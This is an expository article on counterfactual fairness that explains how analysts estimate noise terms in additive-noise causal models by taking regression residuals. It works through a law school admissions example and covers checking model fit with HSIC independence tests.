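# Recovering noise terms in additive-noise causal models for counterfactual fairness

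## Noise terms, counterfactuals and the fairness criterion

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging automated predictions about people, such as the accident rate an insurer predicts for a driver or the grades a law school predicts for an applicant. A predictor meets it if each person would have received the same prediction had their race or sex been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*.

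Nobody can observe the same person under a different race, so anyone applying the criterion has to work out what the person's grades, test score and other features would have been. This requires a causal model of how race affects the features and an estimate of everything about the person that the model leaves out. The model represents these omitted factors as noise terms, and recovering them from data is much of the practical difficulty of counterfactual fairness.

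### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise term. Suppose the variable is an applicant's admission test score, X, and its only named cause is a protected attribute, A, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions must not depend. With A coded as 0 or 1, the simplest equation is

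X = αA + U

α is the effect of the attribute on the score. U is the noise term, an unobserved input that represents every cause of the score not named in the model, such as the applicant's schooling or poor sleep before the test. This is an additive-noise model because U is added. The general form is X = f(A) + U, where f can be any function and can also take other features as inputs. The analyst completes the model by specifying a probability distribution for U, which describes how the unnamed causes vary from person to person.

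The equation looks like a regression and can be mistaken for one. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) distinguishes the two. A regression equation describes data, and its error term is whatever the fitted line fails to account for. The noise term in a structural equation represents real factors that influence the variable and that the named causes do not affect. An analyst can compute regression errors from any dataset, but whether they equal the structural noise depends on causal assumptions that the regression does not supply.

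The equations can be drawn as a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects. A variable's descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through other variables. The test score is a descendant of A, and so is anything that depends on the score, such as an admission decision. Plecko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the graph's assumptions lie in the arrows the analyst leaves out, because including an arrow from A to X only allows for an effect, while omitting it rules the effect out.

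An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting A to another value, a', turns the equation for the score into X = αa' + U. The noise U keeps its value because nothing in the model affects it.

### Computing a counterfactual for one person

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this account of counterfactuals, computes them in three steps. In the general form that Pearl (2013) gives in *Structural counterfactuals*, they run as follows:

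1. Abduction: use what is known about the person to update the distribution of the noise terms, from P(U) to P(U | evidence).
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the hypothetical value, here A = a'.
3. Prediction: solve the modified equations, using the updated distribution of the noise.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a small example with a student named Joe, whose values for after-school programme attendance, homework and exam score are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The model has homework = 0.5 × programme + U_H and exam = 0.7 × programme + 0.4 × homework + U_E. Substituting Joe's values gives 0.75 for both U_H and U_E. To calculate what his exam score would have been if he had done twice the homework, they delete the homework equation, set homework to 2 and keep U_E at 0.75, which gives 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

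All of Joe's variables are observed and each noise term is additive, so abduction is subtraction and gives one noise value per equation. With less evidence, or with equations of another form, abduction gives a distribution over possible noise values, so the counterfactual is also a distribution.

If U has the same distribution in both groups, the mean score at A = 1 minus the mean score at A = 0 equals the average effect α, and an analyst can estimate α from a large sample without knowing any individual's noise. But the score one applicant would have received at A = a' is αa' + U, where U is that applicant's own noise, and only that applicant's record contains information about it.

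The average effect of a choice can differ from its effect in an individual case. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) repeats an example in which someone offers $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and the player guesses heads and loses. On average, guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference to the winnings. But this player's loss shows that the coin landed tails, so guessing heads made a difference of $10,000 on this flip. The way the coin landed corresponds to the noise term, and the loss is the evidence used to recover it.

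Using the same noise value in the actual and hypothetical worlds is an assumption. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, warns that even experts can misread an equation such as X = A + U. The equation requires each person to have a single noise value, whatever value A takes. A model in which a person's noise value differs between A = 0 and A = 1 could fit the same data and give different counterfactuals.

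### The definition

Let Ŷ be a prediction of some outcome Y, and write Ŷ_a(U) for the prediction a person with noise U would receive after an intervention that sets A to a. Kusner and colleagues call Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and attribute value a,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a'(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a' that A can take. The part to the right of the bar is the evidence for abduction. It is the same on both sides, since both sides concern one person with one actual history. Only the subscript changes. In words, given everything on record about a person, the prediction must have the same distribution under the actual attribute and under the changed one. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) puts the same definition as a procedure: change the attribute, generate the person's counterfactual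 features (the features the model assigns to that person, with the same noise, after the change) and see whether the output stays constant.

Counterfactual fairness differs from comparing two applicants who have the same score but belong to different groups. If X = A + U and the predictor is Ŷ = λU, people with score x have noise x − a if their attribute is a and x − a' if it is a', so their predictions differ by λ(a' − a). The predictor is still counterfactually fair, because it depends on the noise alone and changing only a person's attribute would not change their prediction.

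It is not enough for the average prediction to stay the same when A changes. Kusner and colleagues object that this rule permits a predictor that strongly favours half the population because of A and strongly disfavours the other half.

Plecko and Bareinboim note that the formula can be read as a requirement on every possible value of a person's noise, or on the average over the values compatible with the evidence, in which case opposite changes can cancel. For a predictor computed from A and X, the two readings agree when A and X determine the noise exactly, because there is then only one value to average over. This is usually the case in an additive-noise model, which is an advantage of such models.

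Their other objection applies on either reading. The definition concerns the total effect of A, which can be zero when two effects offset each other. In their example, women at a company perform better than men, an executive's bias raises men's pay, and these effects cancel exactly. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries satisfy the definition despite the bias. Kusner and colleagues offer a variant that restricts the requirement to chosen causal paths, but using it requires deciding which paths are unfair.

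Counterfactual fairness also differs from demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group. Silva constructs a predictor that satisfies demographic parity but is not counterfactually fair, because equal group distributions do not constrain how any one person's prediction would change if their protected attribute were different.

### Why a predictor can use noise terms

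The simplest way to make a predictor counterfactually fair is to make it a function only of variables that are not descendants of A, which Kusner and colleagues prove is sufficient.

For the proof, let W be a non-descendant of A. Repeatedly replacing each cause of W with its own equation leaves only noise terms. A never appears in these substitutions, since otherwise it would affect W. So W = h(U) for some function h that does not involve the equation for A. Intervening on A therefore does not change W, so W_a(u) = W_a'(u) = h(u) for every noise value u. Both sides of the definition use the same distribution from abduction, P(U | X = x, A = a). W then has the same distribution on both sides, and so does any function of non-descendants.

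Noise terms qualify because no arrow in the graph points into U, so U is not a descendant of A. Any function of U is therefore counterfactually fair according to the model, though the quantity an analyst recovers from real data may not be U. Noise terms are often the only useful inputs that qualify, because race and sex can affect nearly everything else in a person's file.

A simpler approach, called fairness through unawareness, deletes A from the inputs and keeps the rest. Kusner and colleagues illustrate its flaw with the example of an insurer that predicts accident rates, Y, from a preference for red cars, X. Aggressive driving, U, leads to both accidents and a preference for red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars more, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In linear form, X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

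Suppose, for example, that α = 2 and β = γ = 1, with two groups of equal size and noise of variance 1. A regression of Y on X alone then has slope ½. Changing a driver's group from 0 to 1 raises X by 2 and the predicted accident rate by 1, although the driving is the same. A regression of Y on both X and A gives Ŷ = X − 2A, which equals U. The fair predictor must take A as an input to cancel the effect of A on X. The converse of the lemma therefore fails, because a predictor can use X, a descendant of A, and still be fair if the influence of A cancels overall.

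However, adding A to an ordinary regression does not always make predictions counterfactually fair. It works for the insurer because A has no effect on accidents. If instead Y = γU + ηA, as it might if discrimination holds back some graduates' careers, the same regression returns γU + ηA, and the prediction changes with A. It is safer to compute U first and give the predictor U without A.

How much an analyst can extract in this way depends on how much the analyst will assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels, in order of increasing strength:

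- Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of A, and requires no causal knowledge beyond which features those are.
- Level 2 postulates unobserved causes of the features, on the basis of knowledge about the domain, and gives the predictor what the observed features imply about them.
- Level 3 writes each feature as a function of its causes plus an additive error, and uses the errors, computed from the observed values, as inputs.

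Level 3 passes the most information to the predictor, but it depends on equations that no data can fully confirm. Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts of such models "conjectures".

### The law school data

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on records of US law students, and *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses the same records as a test case. They come from the Law School Admission Council's Bar Passage Study, which followed students who entered law school in fall 1991. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the council wanted to know how minority students fared in law school and on the bar exam after anecdotal reports of low pass rates among Black examinees.

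The full study holds 27,478 entering students, by the count in *A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014), or roughly 70% of that year's class. Its 163 schools were nearly all of the 172 then accredited, as *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports. Kusner and colleagues describe a version with 21,790 students. For each student they use race, sex and three academic measures, whose ranges *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists:

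| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPA | Grade average before law school | 1.5 to 4.0 |
| LSAT | Admission test score, on the scale of the time | 11 to 48 |
| FYA | First-year average in law school, standardised | −3.35 to 3.48 |

The task is to predict FYA from what a school knows at admission. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect all three measures, which leaves Level 1 with nothing to work on. Their Level 2 model adds an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge, as a common cause of all three. At Level 3, with R for race and S for sex, each measure has an equation of the form

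GPA = b + w_R R + w_S S + U_GPA

with its own coefficients and its own noise term. The model takes the noise terms to be independent of race and sex, but allows them to be correlated with one another, as one would expect of grades and test scores from the same student.

The data are old, and *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) noted that nobody had run a comparable national study with individual records. The data also cover students who had already enrolled, while the imagined user is a school choosing among applicants. Schools had selected these students partly on their grades and test scores, so noise that was unrelated to race among all applicants could well be related to it among those who got in.

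## Fitting the equations and recovering the noise by subtraction

The example of Joe the student used known equations. In practice, the analyst first has to estimate them from the records of many people. The analyst then subtracts the fitted function's value from the observed value and uses the residual as the recovered noise, Û.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, add this fitting step before Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. Someone who starts with only a table of data must also decide which variables cause which, so the full procedure has six steps:

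1. Order the variables so that causes come before their effects. Race and sex usually come first.
2. Choose each feature's direct causes from the variables that precede it in the order.
3. Regress each feature on its direct causes, which gives a fitted function f̂ for that feature.
4. For each person and each feature, subtract the fitted value from the observed value: Û = x − f̂(observed causes).
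5. Replace A with a' in every equation.
6. Recompute the features in order. Evaluate each f̂ at a' and at the new values of any earlier features, then add the person's own Û.

Step 3 uses everyone's data, while steps 4 to 6 concern one person at a time.

### A worked applicant

Consider a law school applicant with two features, a grade average G and a test score L. Suppose that A affects both, that grades also affect the test score, and that the regressions gave these equations (the numbers are invented):

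G = 3.2 − 0.4A + U_G

L = 10 + 8G − 3A + U_L

The applicant has A = 1, G = 3.1 and L = 33. The fitted grade average for A = 1 is 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8. The fitted test score, using the applicant's actual grades, is 10 + 8 × 3.1 − 3 = 31.8. Subtraction gives

Û_G = 3.1 − 2.8 = 0.3

Û_L = 33 − 31.8 = 1.2

Setting A to 0 and keeping both noise values gives the counterfactual features:

G = 3.2 + 0.3 = 3.5

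L = 10 + 8 × 3.5 + 1.2 = 39.2

The test score rises by 6.2 points, 3 of which come from the direct effect of A. The other 3.2 come through grades, since the grade average rises by 0.4 and each grade point is worth 8 test points. Step 6 has to follow the causal order because an analyst who changed A but left G at 3.1 would get a score of 36 and miss the effect through grades.

Setting a' equal to the applicant's actual A should return exactly 3.1 and 33, which is a useful check on the code. The check can reveal programming errors but not modelling errors, because the code subtracts and then adds back the same fitted function, however poor the fit.

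An additive equation can also produce values above a variable's maximum. For example, an applicant with A = 1 and a grade average of 3.9 would get a counterfactual average of 4.3 on a scale that stops at 4.0. It helps to count such cases before using the results.

### Choosing the direct causes

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) divide this work between a domain expert, who proposes the causal graph, and a modelling expert, who turns it into equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that the graph has no cycles, so that the variables can be put in order, and that there are no hidden common causes, which they admit is hard to test.

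Experts can disagree about how even two features are causally related. In the Level 3 model of Kusner and colleagues, grades and test scores each depend on race and sex alone. Kilbertus and colleagues, using the same law school study, add an arrow from grades to test scores.

In the worked example, dropping that arrow means regressing L on A alone. With a large sample, the result is L = 35.6 − 6.2A, and the applicant's residual is 33 − 29.4 = 3.6. This equals 8 × 0.3 + 1.2, so the test residual now also contains the noise from grades. But the counterfactual score is still 35.6 + 3.6 = 39.2.

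The two methods agree because, when the equations are linear and grades have the same effect in both groups, changing A shifts everyone's score by the difference between the group means. The regression of L on A alone estimates that difference. The choice of method matters more if the effect of grades differs between groups. If each grade point added 8 test points when A = 0 but only 6 when A = 1, this applicant's above-average grades would add another 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points to the change, which the regression on A alone would leave out.

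Leaving A out of an equation is a more serious error. Suppose the analyst assumes that A affects the test score only through grades, and regresses L on G alone. With two groups of equal size and a standard deviation of 0.4 for U_G, the fitted equation is L = 4 + 9.5G. The slope is too steep because G is also a proxy for A.

| Inputs to the equation for L | Recovered noise for L | Counterfactual L |
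|---|---|---|
| G and A (correct) | 1.2 | 39.2 |
| A only | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| G only | −0.45 | 36.8 |

When G is the only input, an applicant who did better than expected on the test appears to have done worse than expected. The residuals also differ by group, averaging 1.2 when A = 0 and −1.2 when A = 1, so a predictor that treated them as noise would be using information about A. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2024) warns that wrongly assuming a feature is unaffected by the protected attribute can create a false sense of security.

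A cautious default is to give each feature all the earlier variables as inputs, since leaving one out assumes that it has no direct effect. Kilbertus and colleagues do this with a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. In their model, satisfaction with the organisation depends on race, satisfaction with managers depends on race and satisfaction with the organisation, and job satisfaction depends on all three. They average the answers to related five-point questions to get roughly continuous features.

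The default does not extend to variables later in the order. If the analyst reversed the arrow and regressed G on both A and L, they would attribute part of the noise in grades to the test score, which grades helped produce. With a standard deviation of about 3.9 for U_L, the applicant's recovered noise for grades would be 0.12 instead of 0.3.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* illustrates how much it can help just to know that A comes first, using simulated data with a binary A and two features. The researchers repeatedly resampled the data, used an algorithm to infer possible causal graphs and computed each person's counterfactual features under each graph. With no prior knowledge, the variance of the first feature's counterfactual value across graphs was 0.146. Requiring A to precede both features reduced it to 0.003.

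When they instead prohibited an arrow from A to that feature, the variance fell to zero, because a feature that A cannot affect keeps its observed value in every counterfactual. The models therefore agree, but their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### Linear and flexible regression

When a feature's only cause is a binary A, any reasonable regression estimates two group means. The choice of function matters once a feature has a continuous cause, as L does.

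If the true relationship is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, the residual contains the part of the curve that the line misses. For example, if extra grade points matter less near the top of the scale, a line predicts too high a test score for applicants with very high grades. These applicants appear to have negative noise even if their scores are typical for their grades. Kilbertus and colleagues fit polynomials of the inputs to allow for curvature. They choose the degree by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to four fifths of the data and measures its errors on the rest.

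Too much flexibility causes overfitting, in which the function follows the noise of the people used to fit it. Their residuals are then too small. For least squares with p coefficients, n people and noise of variance σ², the average variance of the residuals is

σ²(1 − p/n)

With 3 coefficients and 1,000 applicants the loss is 0.3%, which hardly matters. With 200 coefficients it is 20%.

In the extreme case, a decision tree keeps splitting the data until each applicant has a separate prediction. It would fit this applicant's score of 33 exactly and give Û_L = 0. The fitted function would have absorbed the applicant's own 1.2 points, so the counterfactual score would be that of some applicant with A = 0 and grades near 3.5.

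A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data, so it has a milder form of the same problem. Robertson and colleagues used random forests to fit a causal model to the law school data, and passed the recovered noise for grades and test scores to a Level 3 predictor as a baseline for their own method. The risk of overfitting depends on the inputs. With only race and sex, a forest can do little more than return group averages, but it can fit individual applicants much more closely if the test score also depends on grades.

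The usual remedy is to compute residuals on held-out data. The analyst divides the applicants into, say, five parts, fits the function on four and computes residuals for the fifth, then repeats this for each part so that everyone's residual comes from a function fitted without their record. Each person's counterfactual should use the same fitted function as their residual, or setting a' = a will not reproduce their observed features. Using held-out residuals also avoids training a predictor on smaller residuals than it will receive in use, since new applicants' records are not used to fit the function.

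### Error that remains in the residual

Held-out residuals are still not the true noise. Since x = f + U and Û = x − f̂, the error is

Û − U = f − f̂

with both functions evaluated at the person's own inputs. If the fitted function is 0.1 too high for people like this applicant, the recovered noise is 0.1 too low.

An error in the constant 3.2 changes the applicant's recovered noise, but it cancels when the analyst adds that noise to the fitted value for A = 0, which contains the same error with the opposite sign. The counterfactual grade average is therefore wrong only by the error in the estimated gap of 0.4.

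With 500 applicants in each group and a standard deviation of 0.4 for U_G, that gap has a standard error of about 0.025. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants belong to one group, the standard error rises to about 0.058. The same estimation error affects every counterfactual grade average, so averaging over many applicants does not reduce it.

Refitting the equations on random samples of the data shows how much a result depends on estimation error. DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, has a function that does this, by default with three quarters of the records each time, and returns the median result with an interval. The interval covers only the uncertainty from fitting the chosen equations. It doesn't cover errors from giving the equations the wrong inputs, because every refit uses the same inputs.

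### Penalties and the group gap

Many regression methods limit overfitting with a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients, including the estimated effect of A, towards zero.

Suppose the penalty shrinks the estimated gap in grades from 0.4 to 0.3. With two groups of equal size, the fitted equation becomes G = 3.15 − 0.3A. The true group means are 3.2 and 2.8, so the groups' mean residuals are 0.05 and −0.05, a gap of 0.1. For the applicant in the worked example, the recovered noise falls from 0.3 to 0.25 and the counterfactual grade average from 3.5 to 3.4. The counterfactual test score then drops from 39.2 to 38.4, even with the correct equation for the test score.

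When ridge regression uses A as its only input and does not penalise the constant, the estimated gap equals the unpenalised gap multiplied by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of squared deviations of A from its mean. With 1,000 applicants split equally, S is 250, and a λ of about 83 produces the shrinkage in the example. With 20,000 applicants, the same λ would leave a gap of only 0.007.

Cross-validation may not prevent the problem, because it selects the penalty that predicts best. In the example, the shrunken gap adds 0.0025 to a residual variance of 0.16, an increase of less than 2%. If the penalty improves predictions elsewhere by more than that, cross-validation will still select it. Kilbertus and colleagues choose their penalty by cross-validation and apply it to all the weights, including those on A.

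The simplest fix is to leave the constant and the coefficient on A out of the penalty. Least squares then makes the residuals sum to zero within each group. (This holds by construction for the data used in fitting, so equal group means in those residuals are no evidence that the model is right.)

Flexible methods can shrink the gap without an explicit penalty. A decision tree with few splits may split only on grades and never on A, in which case its residuals have much the same fault as those from the regression on G alone.

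### Where the noise distribution matters

Once the analyst has fitted the function, the subtraction does not depend on the distribution of the noise. The applicant in the worked example has a U_G of 0.3 whether that distribution is bell-shaped or skewed. The original P(U) only has to allow this value.

The distribution can matter earlier, when the analyst fits the function. Kilbertus and colleagues assume normally distributed noise because it makes fitting efficient, and note that their approach extends to other distributions. Under their assumption, the probability density of a residual u is proportional to exp(−u²/2σ²). Multiplying the densities for all applicants and taking logarithms shows that the maximum-likelihood function is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. If the density were instead proportional to exp(−|u|/b), the maximum-likelihood function would minimise the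 sum of absolute residuals. For a feature that depends only on A, minimising squared residuals gives each group's mean, while minimising absolute residuals gives each group's median.

Suppose a few very low grades pull the mean for A = 1 down to 2.7 while the median stays at 2.8, and that both are 3.2 for A = 0. Least squares would give the applicant a recovered noise of 0.4 and a counterfactual grade average of 3.6. Median regression would give 0.3 and 3.5.

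If the noise has the same distribution in both groups, the mean-based and median-based estimates of the gap between the groups converge as the sample grows, because any skew moves the mean away from the median by the same amount in each group. A large difference between the two estimates in a large sample suggests that the noise differs between the groups.

The variance of the noise also matters when one penalty covers several equations. Kilbertus and colleagues divide each equation's squared residuals by its noise variance before adding the penalty, which is equivalent to giving each equation its own penalty of λσ². On the scales of the worked example, the variance of U_L is about 15 and that of U_G is 0.16, so the penalty would be nearly 100 times heavier for the test score and would shrink the estimated gap in test scores much more than the gap in grades. Without a penalty, and with independent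 noise terms, the variances don't affect the coefficients.

Finally, the distribution of the noise matters when the observed features do not determine the noise. If the applicant had no test score on record, U_L could take any value its distribution allows, and the counterfactual score would be 38 + U_L. A yes-or-no feature also leaves its noise undetermined, and *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) approximates the distribution of the noise in such cases.

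### Software

Several libraries perform the subtraction. *DoWhy-GCM* (Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues, 2022) describes the part of DoWhy that handles structural causal models. The user supplies a causal graph and a table of data, assigns a type of equation to each variable, fits the model and asks for counterfactuals or other results. According to DoWhy's *Types of graphical causal models*, the function in an additive-noise model can be any regression, and the recovered noise is the residual. Microsoft's *causica.distributions.noise* documents a similar way to extract noise from samples.

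DoWhy can choose the equations automatically, and it tries to pick forms that let it recover the noise. The user should still inspect the choices. The documentation advises storing categories as text. If race is coded as the numbers 1 to 8, a linear regression will treat the difference between groups 2 and 4 as twice the difference between groups 2 and 3.

DoWhy's *Computing Counterfactuals* works through an example with a known answer. X is a dose of medication, Y is a bodily measurement and Z is a cholesterol level. The code generates 1,000 records from Y = −2X + U_Y and Z = 80 + 3Y + U_Z. One patient has X = 0, Y = 5 and Z = 110, so the true values of U_Y and U_Z are 5 and 15. With a dose of 5, the patient would have had Y = −5 and Z = 80. The software returns −4.82 and 80.62, and the documentation attributes the differences to errors in the estimated coefficients.

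According to the documentation, the calculation must use the patient's recovered noise, not a new random draw. The average Z at that dose is 50, 30 points below this patient's counterfactual value.

Tests on simulated data give a wider picture of accuracy because researchers know the true noise. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) reports that, on simulated datasets with 10 to 100 variables, DoWhy's counterfactuals had a typical error of at most 0.03 when the equations were linear and 0.04 to 0.2 when they were not. The paper's proposed neural network did worse because it had learned its equations from the true noise values and lost accuracy when it had to use recovered ones.

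*A Fixed-Point Approach for Causal Generative Modeling* (2024) directly measures how well a neural network for additive-noise models recovers the noise. Given the true causal graph, the network recovered at least 96% of the noise signal. In the worst case, it recovered just over 90% when given only a variable order predicted by another model.

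## Checking the recovered noise, and what no check can show

For real applicants, unlike simulated ones, the true noise is unknown, so the analyst can't compare the residuals with it. The analyst has to check instead whether the residuals have the properties the noise should have.

The main such property is independence. In the models so far, the noise in the test score is independent of an applicant's race and grades. If the model and the fitted function are both right, the residuals should be independent of race and grades too. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, call this independence a "testable proxy" for a correct additive-noise model. Finding dependence is a reason to reject the model. Finding none is weaker evidence in its favour, because some wrong models also imply independence.

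### Why zero correlation proves nothing

Least squares makes the residuals exactly uncorrelated with every regressor in the data used for fitting, whether or not the model is right. If a regressor were still correlated with the residuals, changing its coefficient would reduce the sum of squared residuals further.

Suppose that equal numbers of applicants have grade averages of 2, 3 and 4, and that their test scores are 24, 32 and 34, so an extra grade point adds less to the score near the top. The least-squares line predicts 25, 30 and 35, which leaves residuals of −1, 2 and −1. These residuals have zero correlation with grades, but an applicant's grade average completely determines the residual. *On Testing Independence and Goodness-of-fit in Linear Models* (2013) makes the general point that when the model is wrong, the residuals are uncorrelated with the regressors but still depend on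 them.

Correlation between the residuals and a variable left out of the regression is more informative. In the earlier example, when the test score was regressed on grades alone, the residuals averaged 1.2 in one group and −1.2 in the other. An analyst who compared the residuals only with grades would have missed this. It is worth testing each feature's residuals against all the variables that come before that feature in the causal order, and always against A.

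### Tests of independence

The usual tool for measuring dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If two quantities are independent, the probability of any combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. HSIC is a distance between the joint distribution and this product, as *Identifying confounders using additive noise models* (2012) explains.

When both quantities take only a few values, the simplest version of HSIC is the sum, over all combinations of a cause x and a residual r, of

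[P(x, r) − P(x)P(r)]²

In the example, a third of applicants have both a grade average of 3 and a residual of 2, whereas only a ninth would if the two were independent. Adding the squared differences for all six combinations of grade average and residual gives 4/27, or about 0.15, although the correlation is zero.

Continuous features rarely take exactly the same value twice, so the general version uses degrees of similarity. The analyst fills in two n × n tables, of the kind that *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) sets out. K_ij is the similarity between the causes of applicants i and j, and M_ij is the similarity between their residuals. A common measure is exp(−(r_i − r_j)²/2s²), which equals 1 for identical residuals and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width s is the analyst's choice, often the median distance between residuals. After centring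 each table, so that every row and column averages zero,

HSIC = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j K_ij M_ij

The sum is large if applicants with similar causes also tend to have similar residuals.

*Least-Squares Independence Regression for Non-Linear Causal Inference under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2011) gives an equivalent definition of HSIC based on covariances. Ordinary correlation measures only the straight-line relationship between the cause and the residual. HSIC is computed from a large family of curved functions of each, by combining the squared covariances between them into one number. With the similarity measure above, the family is rich enough that HSIC is zero only when the cause and the residual are independent.

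A sample HSIC is never exactly zero, so the analyst needs to know how large it could be by chance. One method approximates its distribution under independence with a gamma distribution and rejects independence if the p-value is below, say, 0.05. Another shuffles the residuals among applicants many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an HSIC at least as large as the original.

A rejection can mean either that the fitted function is wrong, as with the straight line above, or that the true noise depends on the causes. If a more flexible regression removes the dependence, the function was probably the problem.

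Errors in fitting also cause false alarms. Each residual contains the fitting error f − f̂, which varies with the causes, so the residuals depend slightly on the causes even when the model is correct. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) calls this the main technical difficulty in proving that such tests work. One remedy is to test residuals from held-out data. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) nevertheless reports substantially better results from using the full dataset for both fitting and testing. The task in that study was to choose between two causal directions, which depends only on which p-value is larger. An analyst who relies on the p-value itself has more reason to split the data.

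Held-out data are also important if the analyst used HSIC to fit the function. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* proposes choosing the function whose residuals have the lowest HSIC, instead of the smallest sum of squares. A low HSIC on the data used for fitting is then partly a result of the fitting. The analyst also has to set the function's constant separately, because adding 5 to every residual does not change HSIC.

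A model that fails overall may still be correct for some of its causes. Schultheiss and Bühlmann test whether the residual is independent of chosen causes once the others are known. Suppose test scores vary more among applicants with low grades, but at any given grade average the residuals have the same distribution in both groups. The estimated direct effect of A, 3 points in the worked example, can still be right for each applicant whose grades stay fixed. The other part of the counterfactual, the change in the test score that comes through grades, is now in doubt.

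### Unequal spread

If the only cause is a binary A, the fitted function is just two group means, so only the noise can be misspecified, not the function's shape.

Consider the grade equation from the worked example, with means of 3.2 when A = 0 and 2.8 when A = 1. Suppose that the noise is normal, but that its standard deviation is 0.4 when A = 0 and 0.2 when A = 1. Writing V for noise with a standard deviation of 1, the true equations are

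G = 3.2 + 0.4V when A = 0

G = 2.8 + 0.2V when A = 1

The applicant with A = 1 and a grade average of 3.1 has a residual of 0.3, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the group mean, so V = 1.5. The true counterfactual grade average is 3.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.8. Subtraction keeps the residual at 0.3 and gives 3.5.

| Observed grade average (A = 1) | Residual | Counterfactual by subtraction | True counterfactual |
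|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3.1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

Strong applicants with A = 1 get too little credit and weak ones get too much. Each applicant's error equals their residual times (0.4/0.2 − 1). These errors cancel across the group, so the estimated average effect of A is still correct.

The residual is also an unfair input to decisions. Suppose a school offers scholarships to applicants whose residual is above 0.4. This threshold is one standard deviation above the mean when A = 0 and two when A = 1, so 15.9% of the first group qualify but only 2.3% of the second. Yet the mean residual is zero in both groups, so its correlation with A is also zero.

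Comparing the whole distribution of residuals across groups reveals the problem. Histograms and standard deviations are a good start. When A is binary, HSIC also compares the two groups' residual distributions. *Semiparametrically Efficient Inference for Kernel Measures of Noise Heterogeneity* (2026) develops HSIC-type tests both for the fit of additive-noise models and for equal noise across treatment groups, allowing for other covariates. An auditor could use the protected attribute as the treatment.

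### Small groups and large ones

These comparisons are weakest for small minorities, the groups an auditor may be most concerned about. For a binary A, the power of the HSIC test depends on n × p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the n applicants. With 1,000 applicants split equally, this product is 250. If only 50 of the 1,000 belong to one group, it is 47.5, the same as for 190 applicants split equally.

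Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 in a large majority and 0.3 in a minority. A standard test of equal variances at the 5% level detects the difference only about a third of the time with 20 people in the minority, and about three quarters of the time with 50. The difference matters because 15.9% of the majority would pass the scholarship cut-off, compared with 9.1% of the minority.

No additive model is exactly right, so with a very large sample, such as the law school study's 21,790 students, a test can reject a model because of a trivial difference in spread between groups. The p-value is then a poor measure of how wrong the counterfactuals are. It is more useful to report each group's standard deviation and the share of each group above the cut-offs that matter for the decision.

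### Missing intermediate variables

There is a general reason to expect additive models to fail these checks. Cai, Qiao and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models*, describe a chain in which X₁ affects X₂ and X₂ affects X₃:

X₂ = 2 tanh(5X₁) + N₂

X₃ = (X₂/2)³ + N₃

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and X₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Both equations are additive, but suppose nobody measured X₂.

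When X₁ = 0, X₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where the cubic curve is almost flat, so the whole range of N₂ changes X₃ by only about 0.03. When X₁ = 0.5, X₂ lies between about 1.5 and 2.5, where the curve is steep, and the same range of N₂ changes X₃ by about 1.5. The residuals from a regression of X₃ on X₁ therefore spread out as X₁ moves away from zero, even though the arrow is right, there is no hidden common cause, and the regression makes no error.

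Linear equations avoid the problem, because substituting one into another gives a third linear equation with additive noise. But many unmeasured variables, such as school quality and family income, lie between race and a test score, and their effects need not be linear. If better schooling raises grades twice as steeply at one group's typical level of schooling as at the other's, the same variation in schooling produces twice the spread in grades, which would explain standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2.

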